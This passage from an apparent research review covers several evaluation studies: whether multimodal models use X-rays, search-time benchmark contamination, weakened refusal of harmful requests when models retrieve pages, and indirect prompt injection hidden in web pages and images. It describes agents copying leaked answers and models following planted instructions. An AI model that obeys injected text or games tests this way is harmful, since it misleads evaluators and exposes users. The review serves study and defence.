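| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 61.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 57.4% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 48.9% |

Three of the five multimodal models clearly use the X-ray, because replacing it changed their answers about twice as often when the correct answer changed as when it stayed the same. They still kept roughly half of their correct answers when the new X-ray contradicted them, though some of this may come from errors in the labels, which mostly derive from radiology reports. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often whether or not the correct answer changed, so it responded to the new image without tracking the medical finding. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, answered "yes" to every question.

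Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model uses the image. Across all the questions, a text-only medical model scored 55.3%, ahead of both LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%), though always answering "no" would have scored 52.0%. On a subset of 452 questions where the finding was always present, the text-only model scored 91.8%, more than any of the multimodal models that use the image, because it answers "yes" to most questions and "yes" was always correct on that subset.

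Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the area of the X-ray that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 18–34% of the correct answers from the three models that use the image, compared with 3–10% when a box of the same size covered a corner. These models therefore use the relevant part of the image some of the time. Their stated confidence was no higher when a correct answer depended on the marked area, so it won't help a doctor tell which answers the image supports.

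Some models do not invent a missing image. Without an X-ray, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer all the questions about findings. Given a photograph of a cat, it replied 1,562 times that it could not answer because there was no chest. Qwen3-VL-32B answered without an image and repeated 64% of the correct answers it had given with one. These models and prompts differ from those in *Mirage*, but the results show that a model can learn to ask for the image.

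Radiologists also outscored the systems here, the reverse of the result on ReXVQA. On 200 questions with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50–73%. The systems differ from those in *Mirage*, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the design of the questions probably accounts for much of the reversal. When the same question appears with both answers equally often, its wording gives no clue to the answer, so only the X-ray can help.

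### Tables, printouts and long documents

Many uploads are documents, such as laboratory printouts, scanned letters or spreadsheets, and medical exams include a few images of this kind. The Polish questions include 20 with tables and 14 with other material such as device printouts, software screens and documents. With reasoning on, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 17 of the table questions and 12 of the others, while the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano correctly answered 11 and 2. In the Japanese laboratory exam, GPT-5 got all five table questions right with the image and averaged 47% without it. Gemini 1.5 Pro got one of the five right with the image and two without it.

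With groups this small, one or two lucky answers can noticeably change a score. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, got four of the 14 printout and document questions right with reasoning off and two with it on. The results still suggest that the best models can usually read a clear table when they receive one.

Exam tables are also easier than real files. Each table comes alone and cropped to the relevant part, while a scan or a long document can lose its content before the model processes anything. The model may then receive a question about "the attached contract" without the contract. Models described missing X-rays in nearly the same situation, and some will probably describe what such contracts usually contain. The image tests did not include documents, so they did not measure how often this happens.

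A file that arrives incomplete may be harder to notice than one that fails entirely. Suppose an analyst uploads an 80-page annual report, but the product passes only the first 50 pages to the model. She asks for the company's total debt. The current figure is in a note on page 63, but the chairman's letter on page 4 mentions last year's. The model can quote and cite page 4 accurately and still give an answer that is a year out of date. Extraction can cause a similar error if it shifts a table column and puts the 2024 figures under the heading for 2025. In both cases the model has reproduced its input correctly, so the analyst could find the mistake only by checking the original file.

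### What a reviewer should run

Anyone who reviews a model's image input should run the same questions with the right image, with no image and with a wrong one. An invented example shows why the first run is not enough. Two models answer 200 yes-or-no questions, half with the answer "yes". In the last column, each image comes from a case with the opposite answer, but the marking still uses the original answers.

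| | Right image | No image | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 160 correct | 100 correct | 40 correct |
| Model B | 156 correct | 150 correct | 152 correct |

With the right images, Model A and Model B score nearly the same, at 160 and 156 correct answers. Model A's score depends on what the images show, since it falls to chance without them and usually follows the wrong image when given one. Model B would have scored nearly as well without the images, so its score is little evidence of how it would handle a patient whose X-ray doesn't match the wording of the question.

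In the run without images, the reviewer should not mention that they are missing, since a real failed upload comes without a warning. The reviewer should separately count replies that ask for the image, because marking them as wrong would penalise the safest behaviour. When substituting wrong images, the reviewer should include some with the same correct answer as the originals, as Lotfinia and colleagues did. Otherwise a model that changes some of its answers whatever the new image shows, such as Mistral-Small-4-119B, could appear to be reading the picture.

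Researchers should report the results with the score that guessing would earn, the number of questions they left out, and any refusals. At least the run without images is also worth repeating in the finished product, because Asadi and colleagues found that chat apps and programming interfaces behaved differently. These runs add little work. Murakami and colleagues put 800 questions to six models with and without images, and describe the total cost of running the models as modest. None of these runs covers instructions hidden in a picture, which require attack tests.

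With small changes, the same design works for files. The reviewer can ask each question with the complete document, without it, and with a copy in which one relevant number has been changed. An answer that uses the changed number must have come from the file. To test for silent failures, the reviewer can also use a scan from which the software can extract no text and a document cut off before the page with the answer. In both cases, the model should report that the text is missing, and the reviewer should count how often it gives a number instead.

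## Benchmark answers found on the web during a test

Liu and colleagues gave four models the Japanese medical licensing exam without web access so that none could look up the answers. Researchers who want to test search can't do that. Most benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, are public, and often their answers are too. A model with web search may therefore find a page that contains both a question and its answer, which is called search-time contamination. This raises the score without showing that the model has the skill being tested, as also happens when the wording of an image question lets a model answer correctly without the image.

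### Leaks into training and leaks during a test

Researchers have known for longer that test questions can leak into training data. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) looked for the questions of six multiple-choice tests with a search engine and in Common Crawl. Between 1% and 47% of the questions had leaked, depending on the test. Models generally did much better on leaked questions from two of the tests, but hardly any better on those from a third, MMLU.

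Search-time contamination can vary from run to run, because it depends on whether the model could search, what it searched for and what was online that day. A leak into training data, by contrast, affects every run. Writing a test after a model's knowledge cutoff doesn't prevent search-time contamination, since anyone can post the answers online once the test is out.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, list five routes by which information about the answers can reach a model, four through training and one during the test. Keeping the questions private closes only one route, the leak of the questions into training data. They argue that a test's creators cannot certify it as free of search-time contamination, so whoever publishes a score has to report on that run. None of the 41 documents they audited addressed all five routes, but their two outside coders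 agreed too little about the fifth route to give a reliable count of how many documents cover it.

### The first measurements

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues gave the first formal account of the problem. In May and June 2025, they ran three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They found that the agents had retrieved copies of the tests from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, on about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 2–4% in GPQA and 1% in SimpleQA. In one case, an agent worked out an answer, then switched to a different one it found in a copy that a third party had uploaded.

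The check looked only at web addresses, flagging any that contained "huggingface" and a short form of the test's name, such as "hle". Han and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore missed answers in papers, on blogs and in Hugging Face copies with different names. It could also raise false alarms, because "athlete" contains "hle" and an address does not show whether the agent saw the answer to the question it was working on. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews. These agents may still have found answers elsewhere.

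Han and colleagues repeated the flagged questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15 points. If 3% of a test's questions are affected, a drop of that size lowers the total score by about half a point. That can decide which leading model ranks first, but it does not explain why one agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam roughly tripled with search.

### Three levels of leakage in medical tests

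A study from June 2026 searched much more widely. It ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent from Alibaba, on 6,803 questions from six medical tests and recorded what the agent retrieved at each step. The study distinguishes three levels of contamination:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage** means that the agent came across a site likely to host test material. The detector checks web addresses against a list that includes Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub, flashcard and exam-preparation sites, and the names of the tests.
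- **Question-context leakage** means that the retrieved text contains material from the question itself, but not the answer.
- **Explicit answer leakage** means that the question and its correct answer appear together. A second language model compares the retrieved text with both, and flags it only if it repeats long stretches of the question word for word and pairs them with the right answer. A similar case with a patient of a different age does not count.

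People checked how accurately the detector flagged explicit answers on two tests. On MedQA, 94.87% of the flagged cases were real (precision), which appears to be 37 of 39. On the first 160 questions of MedBullets, precision was 100%, and the detector caught 83.33% of the real cases (recall). It flagged only ten cases in all of MedBullets, so the recall figure probably comes from six or twelve real cases.

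The study gives no such figures for the other two levels. Its list of address patterns also includes "question" and "test", so it may well flag an ordinary medical page about a blood test. This would help explain why questions with metadata leakage had higher accuracy than average on four of the tests but lower accuracy on the other two.

Commercial agents found leaked answers at very different rates. On the first 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research visited a page containing the question and its answer 60 times, Step Deep Research did so nine times, and Valyu, which searches more restricted sources, never did. Gemini scored 99% with search and 97% without it, so search of any kind added at most two percentage points. A high leakage rate doesn't necessarily inflate a score much if the model would have answered correctly anyway.

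Valyu did retrieve answers for 65% or 78% of 100 questions (the study gives both figures) on PubMedQA, a test built from the abstracts of medical papers. Whether this is contamination is debatable, because Han and colleagues' definition requires the leaked text to derive from the test, and here the papers came first. An agent that answers a research question by finding the paper that investigated it has done what a researcher would do, but it has not shown that it can reason from unfamiliar evidence.

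### A 15-point gain on MedMCQA

MedMCQA consists of four-option questions from Indian postgraduate medical entrance exams. The study used 2,089 of them, leaving out the shorter half of the set because those questions mostly test simple recall. Tongyi DeepResearch answered 72.47% correctly without search and 87.34% with it. It retrieved explicit answers for 507 questions, or 24%, and got more than 95% of those right.

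Some of the gain must come from ordinary research. The table assumes that the agent answered exactly 95% of the 507 questions correctly. If so, it answered about 85% of the remaining 1,582 correctly, well above its 72% average without search. The agent had found no explicit answers to those remaining questions, or at least none that the detector caught. Some of the gain probably also comes from copied answers. How much depends on how well the agent would have done on the 507 questions if it had searched without finding the answers.

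| Assumed accuracy on the 507 questions without the leaked answers | Points of the total score due to leaked answers |
|---|---|
| 95%, the same as with them | 0 |
| 85%, as on the other questions with search | 2.5 |
| 72%, the average without search | 5.5 |
| 25%, blind guessing | 17 |

The last row is unrealistic because its figure exceeds the whole gain, which would mean that search otherwise lowered the score. The first three rows are all possible.

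The study reports inflation of up to 4% across the six tests. This is consistent with comparing an agent's score on all questions with its score on those without leaked answers, as in the second row. If the agent got all 507 questions right, the same calculation would give 4.1 points.

That method assumes that contaminated and clean questions are equally hard, but either group may be harder. Websites may copy classic exam questions most often, and a model may already have learned those in training, so the comparison would overstate the effect of the leak. But an agent also tends to search longer when a question is hard, which gives it more chances to find the answer and would make the comparison understate the effect. When Han and colleagues tested agents on GPQA, the agents did no better on contaminated questions than on clean ones, which suggested that the leaks were harmless. But when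 the researchers blocked Hugging Face and repeated the same questions, the accuracy of Perplexity's Deep Research agent fell.

The medical study also tracked the agent's answers within each run. On MedMCQA, its current answer was correct 19% of the time before it retrieved an explicit answer and 79% afterwards. This comparison keeps the question the same but exaggerates the change, because steps before the agent had given any answer counted as wrong. It also cannot show whether the agent would have reached the right answer a few pages later anyway.

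Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, control for question difficulty by planting the leak themselves. They test each question in three versions: one with only the permitted sources, one with an added source that gives the correct answer, and one in which that source gives a wrong answer of the same type and similar length. On 135 questions, three small models scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher when the planted answer was correct than when it was wrong. The models therefore followed the planted answer, rather than scoring higher merely because it was present. This difference may overstate the inflation from a real leak because it combines the help from a correct answer with the harm from a wrong one.

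### Searching to confirm what the model already knows

An agent can also do well on a search test without discovering much, even if no answers have leaked. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined this on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI designed to require long, persistent browsing. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, compared with about 20–26% for the other five models tested.

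The researchers then let the models search a fixed collection of documents after removing all evidence for the correct answers. Average accuracy fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when the same models had no search. The researchers conclude that the models mainly use search to confirm their own guesses and do badly when they find no confirmation. In the search records, more than half of the queries were based on ideas that first appeared in the model's own reasoning. When a model retrieved evidence for the right answer, it used that evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

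The models' low use of evidence is a weakness, and it fits with Walters and colleagues' finding that models can retrieve a current fact and still give the old one. The experiment with missing evidence is harder to interpret. Many of the remaining documents were chosen to look relevant without containing the answer, so the models were searching unusually misleading material. A model that abandons a guess because it finds no support may also be behaving sensibly. The researchers think it should keep a plausible answer, but a pharmacist would probably prefer to be told that the model could not confirm one.

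The paper's remedy is a new test of 335 questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the test was built. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored 28–43%, compared with 51–77% on BrowseComp. The paper describes the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but in its results the drop ranges from 14 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 36 for Seed 2.0. People who had not helped write the questions solved 30% of those they tried from BrowseComp and 31% from the new test, which suggests the new questions are not simply harder.

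Prior knowledge may not explain the whole drop, however. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with only 9 billion parameters, which should hold much less knowledge than models a hundred times its size. Its score still fell from 61.6% on BrowseComp to 31.3% on the new test, with filters against leaked answers switched on. Part of the drop may come from agents having trained on questions that resemble BrowseComp's, or from search tools finding recent and obscure pages less easily.

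The new test also changed the ranking less than the paper suggests. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth, but the top four were all closed models that had placed in the top five on BrowseComp.

### Remedies and what they cost

Blocking websites is the easiest remedy. Pang and colleagues block dataset pages on Hugging Face, repositories on GitHub, and any address that contains a test's name, and they apply similar rules to search queries and results. But copies turn up in new places. Han and colleagues found that third parties had re-uploaded tests whose creators restricted access, sometimes after removing the canary string, a marker that helps developers keep a test out of training data. Broad rules also block useful pages, since GitHub hosts the documentation for much software. An agent tested without access to those pages differs from the one customers use.

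A frozen page collection gives every agent the same documents. BrowseComp-Plus, as *CORE* (2026) describes it, combines 830 BrowseComp questions with 100,195 saved web documents. *CAFE* (2026) notes that live search is more realistic, but its changing results make a test hard to repeat. People also have to check that the saved documents support the answers. Finding a page among 100,000 is easier than finding it on the whole web, so a newer version uses about 553 million documents and keeps only questions for which those documents support every step.

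Freezing the pages does not remove what a model already knows. A frozen collection also cannot show whether a product finds this week's drug label, because nothing in it changes. Scores also depend on the search program, and BrowseComp-Plus reports that a better one doubled some agents' accuracy on the same documents.

If a benchmark's questions are kept private, nobody can post the answers online unless the test leaks. But outsiders then can't check the questions for mistakes or repeat the test. The questions are also harder to keep private when an agent can search the web, because it may send parts of them to an outside search company. And if the questions come from published papers, as in PubMedQA, the agent can find those papers even if the test itself isn't online.

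Newly written questions guard against both leaked answers and prior knowledge, but only for a while, and they take a lot of work. For the 90-day test, three people tried to solve each question, and the researchers dropped it if any of them succeeded within half an hour. The 335 remaining questions therefore took at least 500 hours of attempted solving, plus the writing and fact-checking. Models released later may learn the facts in training. The researchers also published the test on Hugging Face, so anyone who runs it with open web search now has to block that page.

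Search logs are the only way to find out afterwards what happened in a run. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the centre's logs and found models looking up solutions during coding and cybersecurity tests. The same problem affects dangerous-capability tests with browsing. *Agent2World* (2025) used a simple check, looking for any sequence of ten words or symbols that appeared in both the pages its agent retrieved and the correct programs, and found none in 50 tasks. This check would catch an exact copy but could miss one with different variable names.

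Careful checking adds to the cost of a test. In the medical study, running the main agent cost $384, and the language model that judged the logs cost another $221. Commercial products may also not provide the records needed for checking. Gemini Deep Research showed only the web addresses it visited and a summary of what it found.

Publishing the logs creates a further risk, because they contain the questions and often the answers. Pang and colleagues found agents that had retrieved the solution records of earlier agents. Han and colleagues warned about such leaks but still released their complete logs so that others could check the results. A safer compromise is to give auditors the full logs and publish only a summary of each run. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) uses this kind of summary, listing the conditions that would allow a leak in each configuration, any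 evidence of a leak, and what remains unknown.

### Why scores with and without search need separate rankings

By August 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had each scored about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam without search, and Grok 4 Heavy had scored 50.7% with it. The scores without search measure how many questions a model can answer from training and reasoning. The score with search also depends on the search tool, the pages online at the time and possibly some copied answers, so ranking all three together would wrongly suggest that Grok 4 Heavy had twice the expertise of the others.

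Two models that use search can reach similar scores in quite different ways. The table shows how many BrowseComp questions each model answered correctly at least once in four attempts.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 73.0% | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4% | 69.8% | 49.4 |

MiniMax ranks slightly ahead of DeepSeek in the middle column, but DeepSeek gained far more from its tools. On the 90-day test, where prior knowledge helped very little, DeepSeek averaged 38.3% and MiniMax 28.0%.

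Leaked answers can also hide a difference between models. In Luo and Peng's experiment, the larger of two Qwen models scored 5.0 points higher than the smaller when both had only the permitted sources. When both had access to the correct answer, the smaller model scored 0.6 points higher, a difference too small to show that it was better.

Scores with search can be compared fairly only if the tests used the same questions, search tool, blocked sites and dates. The ranking a buyer needs depends on the product. A hospital that will run a model on a closed network should compare scores without search. A news organisation that wants an assistant for current events should compare scores with search on recently written questions, preferably from tests that used the search tool its staff will have.

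## Experiments on refusal of harmful requests when a model can retrieve pages

Search affects safety scores as well as benchmark scores. Developers train chat models to refuse requests that could help someone cause harm, and researchers test this by sending a model several hundred such requests and counting the refusals. In the simplest version of the test, the model has no tools and receives only text. The refusal rate measured this way may not hold for a product that can fetch web pages.

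The only attacker in these experiments is the user who makes the request. The pages the model retrieves are real and unaltered, unlike the hostile pages in attack tests.

### The same models with and without retrieval

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, compared five models with and without retrieval: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. One of their three retrieval setups searched Wikipedia, and the other two searched the web. Another language model graded the answers. The table shows refusal rates averaged over the five models and, where there was retrieval, over the three setups.

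| Test | No retrieval | Retrieval | Retrieval with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (XSTest) | 97% | 80% | 86% |
| Harmful requests (SafeArena) | 84% | 61% | 73% |
| Questions about bias (BBQ) | 90% | 66% | 80% |
| Questions about bias (AIR-Bench) | 75% | 52% | 60% |

Refusal fell in all 60 combinations of model, test and retrieval setup. The safety instructions told the model to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards. On average, they recovered between a third and three fifths of the loss. With them, refusal returned to its original level in only two combinations and fell further in nine, usually by a point or two.

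The bias results are harder to interpret than the results on harmful requests. Yu and colleagues shortened the BBQ questions so that a search engine could handle them, and some became questions such as whether men or women are more likely to hold a certain job. A model that answers with employment statistics it looked up has not refused, but it hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

This also affects the paper's most striking claim, that models with retrieval often behave less safely than "uncensored" models without it. The uncensored models were versions of the four open models, modified to remove their tendency to refuse. The ordinary models with retrieval refused less often than these versions in 14 of 24 comparisons on the bias tests, but in none on the two tests of harmful requests.

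The retrieval software also adds its own instructions to search, fetch and summarise, so the comparison changes more than the retrieved text. Yu and colleagues suggest that these instructions direct the model towards finishing the task and away from judging whether it should. In a further test on one small Llama model, most of the drop occurred with a single retrieved document, and retrieving more documents or more accurate ones made little difference. This result fits their suggestion, but the test did not separate the effect of the documents from that of the instructions.

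Wikipedia search lowered refusal rates less in larger models. With search, the smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, refused 31 to 58 percentage points less often on the four tests, while the largest, with 27 billion, refused 6 to 23 points less often. A text-only safety score is therefore a particularly poor guide to a small model with retrieval, but it also overstates how often the largest model refuses when it has search.

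### What the page adds and what the tool adds

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, separated the effect of the page from the effect of fetching it. The team, from the National University of Singapore, tested eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on 320 harmful requests. They paired the requests with 1,405 real web pages, which they had saved so that every model received the same text. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a grade of 3 or more counted as harmful compliance.

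The rate of harmful compliance was 28.7% without retrieval and 47.1% when the model fetched a page. Another table in the paper lists these rates as 24.6% and 46.4%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but the increase is similar in both tables. In every retrieval run, the user supplied the page's address and asked for an answer based on it, so the 47.1% figure does not estimate how often a model would comply if it had to decide for itself whether to search.

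The next table gives the average grade in four conditions. In the last condition, the model fetched the page in response to a harmless instruction and received the harmful request in the following message.

| Model | No page | Page pasted into the prompt | Page fetched after the request | Page fetched before the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.94 | 2.83 | 3.22 | 2.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.97 | 3.03 | 3.45 | 3.18 |
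| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.68 | 2.59 | 3.07 | 2.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.92 | 2.70 | 2.64 | 2.43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.46 | 2.17 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 2.76 | 2.74 | 2.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.78 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.17 | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.55 |
| Average | 1.80 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.44 |

Pasting the page into the prompt, with no tool involved, raised the average grade by 0.67, so the page itself accounts for more than three quarters of the total rise of 0.86. Fetching the same page with a tool raised the average by another 0.19. For Qwen2.5-32B, Granite and Llama, however, the grade was slightly lower with the tool than with the pasted page, though none of these three differences was statistically significant.

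Nawal and colleagues attribute the tool's effect to "commitment bias", in which a model that has begun a harmful task by fetching the page is less likely to refuse. Their main evidence is the comparison between the last two columns. Seven of the eight models complied less when the fetch came before the harmful request, and the average drop across all eight was 0.22. Granite showed no such effect.

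The extra message could itself have given the model another chance to refuse, so the researchers tested six of the models with a harmless exchange before the usual request. That lowered the grade by 0.10, about a third of the reduction from fetching the page earlier, so the order of events does seem to matter. Commitment could explain this, but the models may also judge a request less well when they have to operate a tool in the same step. On ordinary trivia questions, fetching the page first raised accuracy from 68.5% to 85.0%, which suggests that these models have trouble operating a tool and answering a question in one step.

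The Llama figures deserve particular caution because in 47% of its runs with the fetched page, Llama wrote another tool call instead of an answer, and GPT-4o graded those calls along with the answers. For all four Qwen models, the paper's confidence interval for the rise over no retrieval lies entirely below the difference in its results tables. For Qwen2.5-32B, the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.40, while the table gives a rise of 0.72. Both show a rise, but its size in these models is uncertain.

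### Pages that warn against the harm

Nawal and colleagues labelled each page on a five-step scale, from opposing the request to directly helping with it. Pages that helped raised the average grade most, to 2.91. Pages that opposed the request, with safety warnings or counterarguments, also raised it, from 1.80 to 2.25, although one would expect a warning to make a model more careful. The paper calls this the "Safe Source Paradox".

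The paper's 25% figure for this effect is the relative rise in the average grade (0.45 divided by 1.80). It does not mean that 25% more of the requests succeeded. The rise was statistically reliable in five of the eight models, and Gemma's grade fell slightly.

The warning pages did not supply most of the harmful content. In 54 cases where such a page had raised the answer's grade, answers from two Qwen models averaged above 4, while the pages averaged about 2 on the same scale. Nawal and colleagues think that a page on the subject, whatever its position, activates related knowledge from training, which the model then uses in its answer. If that is right, removing dangerous pages from the search results will not solve the problem.

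Replacing the pages with unrelated ones lowered the average grade to 1.72, slightly below the grade with no page at all, so relevance did matter. This is also good evidence that calling a tool is not enough by itself to weaken refusal. It is weaker evidence that the model recognised the harm again, because the request still asked for an answer based on the page. A model could reply that the page had nothing on the subject, and the grader would count that as safe.

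In a closer test, the researchers kept the warning pages but replaced the words specific to the harmful subject. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the estimated probability that an answer would begin like a refusal was 83% without a page, 18% with the original page and 65% with the altered one. The 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. This supports the explanation based on relevance, but the researchers had chosen cases in which the original page had already weakened refusal, so almost any change to the page would probably have restored some refusals.

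Nawal and colleagues summarise the separate effects in a formula:

rise in grade = relevance + commitment × *b* + stance × *s*

Here *b* is 1 if the model fetches the page after receiving the harmful request, and 0 otherwise. *s* runs from 0 for a page that opposes the request to 1 for a page that directly helps. For a warning page, *s* is 0, so the rise of 0.45 comes only from relevance and commitment. If commitment adds its average of 0.22 in this case, relevance adds only about 0.23. Roughly half of the "paradox" would then come from when the model fetched the page rather than its content.

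### Closed models and filters

The effects were mostly smaller in six closed or commercially hosted models. Warning pages raised the grade by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini Flash models. The commitment effect was reversed for DeepSeek-V3, which complied with 23.1% of requests when it fetched the page after the request and 32.7% when it fetched the page first.

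Those figures for warning pages leave out requests to reproduce copyrighted material, where the result was very different. On these requests, warning pages lowered the grade by 1.75 to 3.38 in four of the six models. Nawal and colleagues excluded them because such pages usually discuss copyright enforcement rather than the work the user asked for. The explanation is reasonable, but it came after the result, and copyright accounts for a quarter of the 320 requests. If the average included them at that weight, warning pages would have made three of the six models safer overall and left a fourth about the same.

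Nawal and colleagues cite Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), who found that retrieved text can also lead models to refuse harmless requests. The Singapore experiments did not measure this. Yu and colleagues did test 250 harmless prompts and found no significant change with retrieval, but they graded whether the answers were harmful, which would not reveal needless refusals.

Many products do not rely on the model's own refusals alone. They also run filters, separate programs that classify requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Nawal and colleagues tested one such filter, Llama Guard, at several points:

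- Applied to the pages, it flagged only 25.5% of them. This is not surprising, since a page can be harmless by itself and still weaken refusal.
- Applied to the answers, it cut harmful compliance with retrieval from 46.4% to 5.1%, and without retrieval from 24.6% to 3.6%. The gap between the two shrank from 22 points to 1.5.
- Applied to the requests alone, on a subset of the test, it flagged 97.1%.

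A product with a good filter could therefore show little of the effect seen in the models without one. However, the filter on answers had a false-positive rate of 21–25% with retrieval, compared with 7–9% without. The requests also came from a public safety test and stated their purpose openly, which makes them easier to flag than requests a careful user would write.

Evidence from finished products is scarce. Yu and colleagues tested OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, which refused 79% of the harmful requests in XSTest, compared with 97% for a model without tools. On the BBQ questions, Operator refused 42%, compared with 92% for the same baseline. Operator also differed from the baseline in its instructions and possibly in its model, so the results don't establish that retrieval caused the drop. They do show that the refusal rate of a model without tools was a poor predictor of Operator's.

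### Models trained to search

Companies increasingly train models to search, and that training might itself affect refusal. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, using Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models to answer harmless factual questions using a search engine, through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. They then sent harmful requests to both the original and the retrained models.

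Under ordinary conditions, search training hardly changed refusal. On a scale from 0 to 100, the Qwen model scored 92.5 with search training and 91.8 without it. For Llama, the scores were 97.1 and 96.2. The models often turned a harmful request into a harmless search, such as one for the legal consequences of the act.

Even under these ordinary conditions, the search-trained Llama model issued harmful queries in 57.1% of cases when it had web search, a weakness that the refusal scores did not show. Yang and colleagues also ran a diagnostic test that made the models search before they could refuse. In that test, query safety was up to about 69% lower than before search training, while refusal and answer safety fell by less.

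Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reward. A query that closely repeats the user's question usually finds the answer, so training favours such queries, even when the question is harmful. Over 200 training steps, the models became more accurate on factual questions while their queries in the diagnostic test became less safe. When the researchers added a penalty for harmful-looking queries to the reward, it restored the queries' safety with little loss of accuracy, but they checked this only with the same diagnostic test.

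The large drop is evidence of a hidden weakness, but it does not show how these models behave with most users. The experiments also did not test the extra safeguards that a company might add. The results still show why a reviewer should grade the queries separately from the final answer, since a model can refuse in its answer after it has already sent a harmful query to a search company and received the results.

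### Requests in other languages

Safety tests are mostly in English. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), the Singapore team's next study, tested ten models on 296 harmful requests in English and six other languages. Each request included the address of a page that would help with it. Four of the models were closed, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1.

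On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of the English requests and 67.4% of the translated ones, with an increase in every model. In one of the languages, the four closed models' fetch rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3%, while their rate for harmless requests stayed at roughly 95%, so a general increase in tool use does not explain the rise. The fetch rate for harmful requests also rose in those four models when the researchers supplied no address.

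After the fetch, the effect of language depended on the model. Among the closed models, the share of harmful answers rose from 46.5% in English to about 63% in the other languages. Among the four smallest models, it fell from 64.3% to about 55%, but this was probably not an improvement. Nawal and colleagues had another model examine the small models' harmless answers. It classed 70.1% of the English ones as real refusals, but only 23.3% to 60.8% of those in other languages, depending on the language. Most of the rest were confused or useless replies.

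The language of the request mattered more than the language of the page, and translating only the page had no consistent effect. A company that tests refusal in English but sells its product worldwide therefore needs to repeat the test with translated requests and count failed answers separately from refusals.

Automated graders produced nearly all the results in these four studies. They generally agreed well with human graders on the samples that people also graded, but agreement was lower outside English. In the language study, native speakers gave the same grade as GPT-4o to 85% of English answers and 78–81% of answers in two other languages. No native speakers checked the other four languages. Errors of this size would not explain a change from 28.7% to 47.1%, but they could account for a difference of a few points between two models.

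### From typed requests to images

A refusal rate for typed requests may not hold for images either. All four studies used text, and Nawal and colleagues say that pages with images, video or embedded PDFs may pose a separate risk. Grok-4 refused six times in the Japanese medical licensing exam, which shows that an image can trigger a safeguard. But those exam questions were legitimate, so the result doesn't tell us whether a model that refuses a harmful request in text would also refuse it in an image. A reviewer would have to test the same requests in both forms.

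## Attack tests with hostile instructions in pages, files and images

In the refusal experiments, the user was the only attacker and the retrieved pages were genuine. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instructions. In an indirect one, the user is honest and someone else plants the instructions in a web page, email, file or picture. This attacker needs no access to the user's account and may never learn who the victims are.

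Greshake and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, demonstrated the attack when companies were just starting to connect chat models to search engines. In one test, an instruction hidden in the middle of a full Wikipedia article led a search assistant built on GPT-4 to run a query that returned a second set of instructions. In another, the planted text spoiled the assistant's search results. A third attack worked even though the researchers had encoded the instructions so that a person could not read them at a glance.

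They also planted an instruction in a picture, which made LLaVA, an early open multimodal model, misidentify what the picture showed. This attack targets the language model, whereas older attacks used tiny changes to pixels to fool image recognition. The image encoder can process the picture correctly and still pass a hostile instruction to the language model.

Because a model processes the user's request and a fetched page as one sequence of tokens, only training keeps it from following instructions in the page. A rule against following any instruction in a document would break ordinary tasks. For example, if an analyst asks an agent to file a form using the steps in a regulator's PDF, the agent should follow those steps. But if someone has added a step that sends a copy of the form to an outside address, it can read just like the others. To reject it, the model has to infer that the analyst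 would not want it.

### What an attacker can gain

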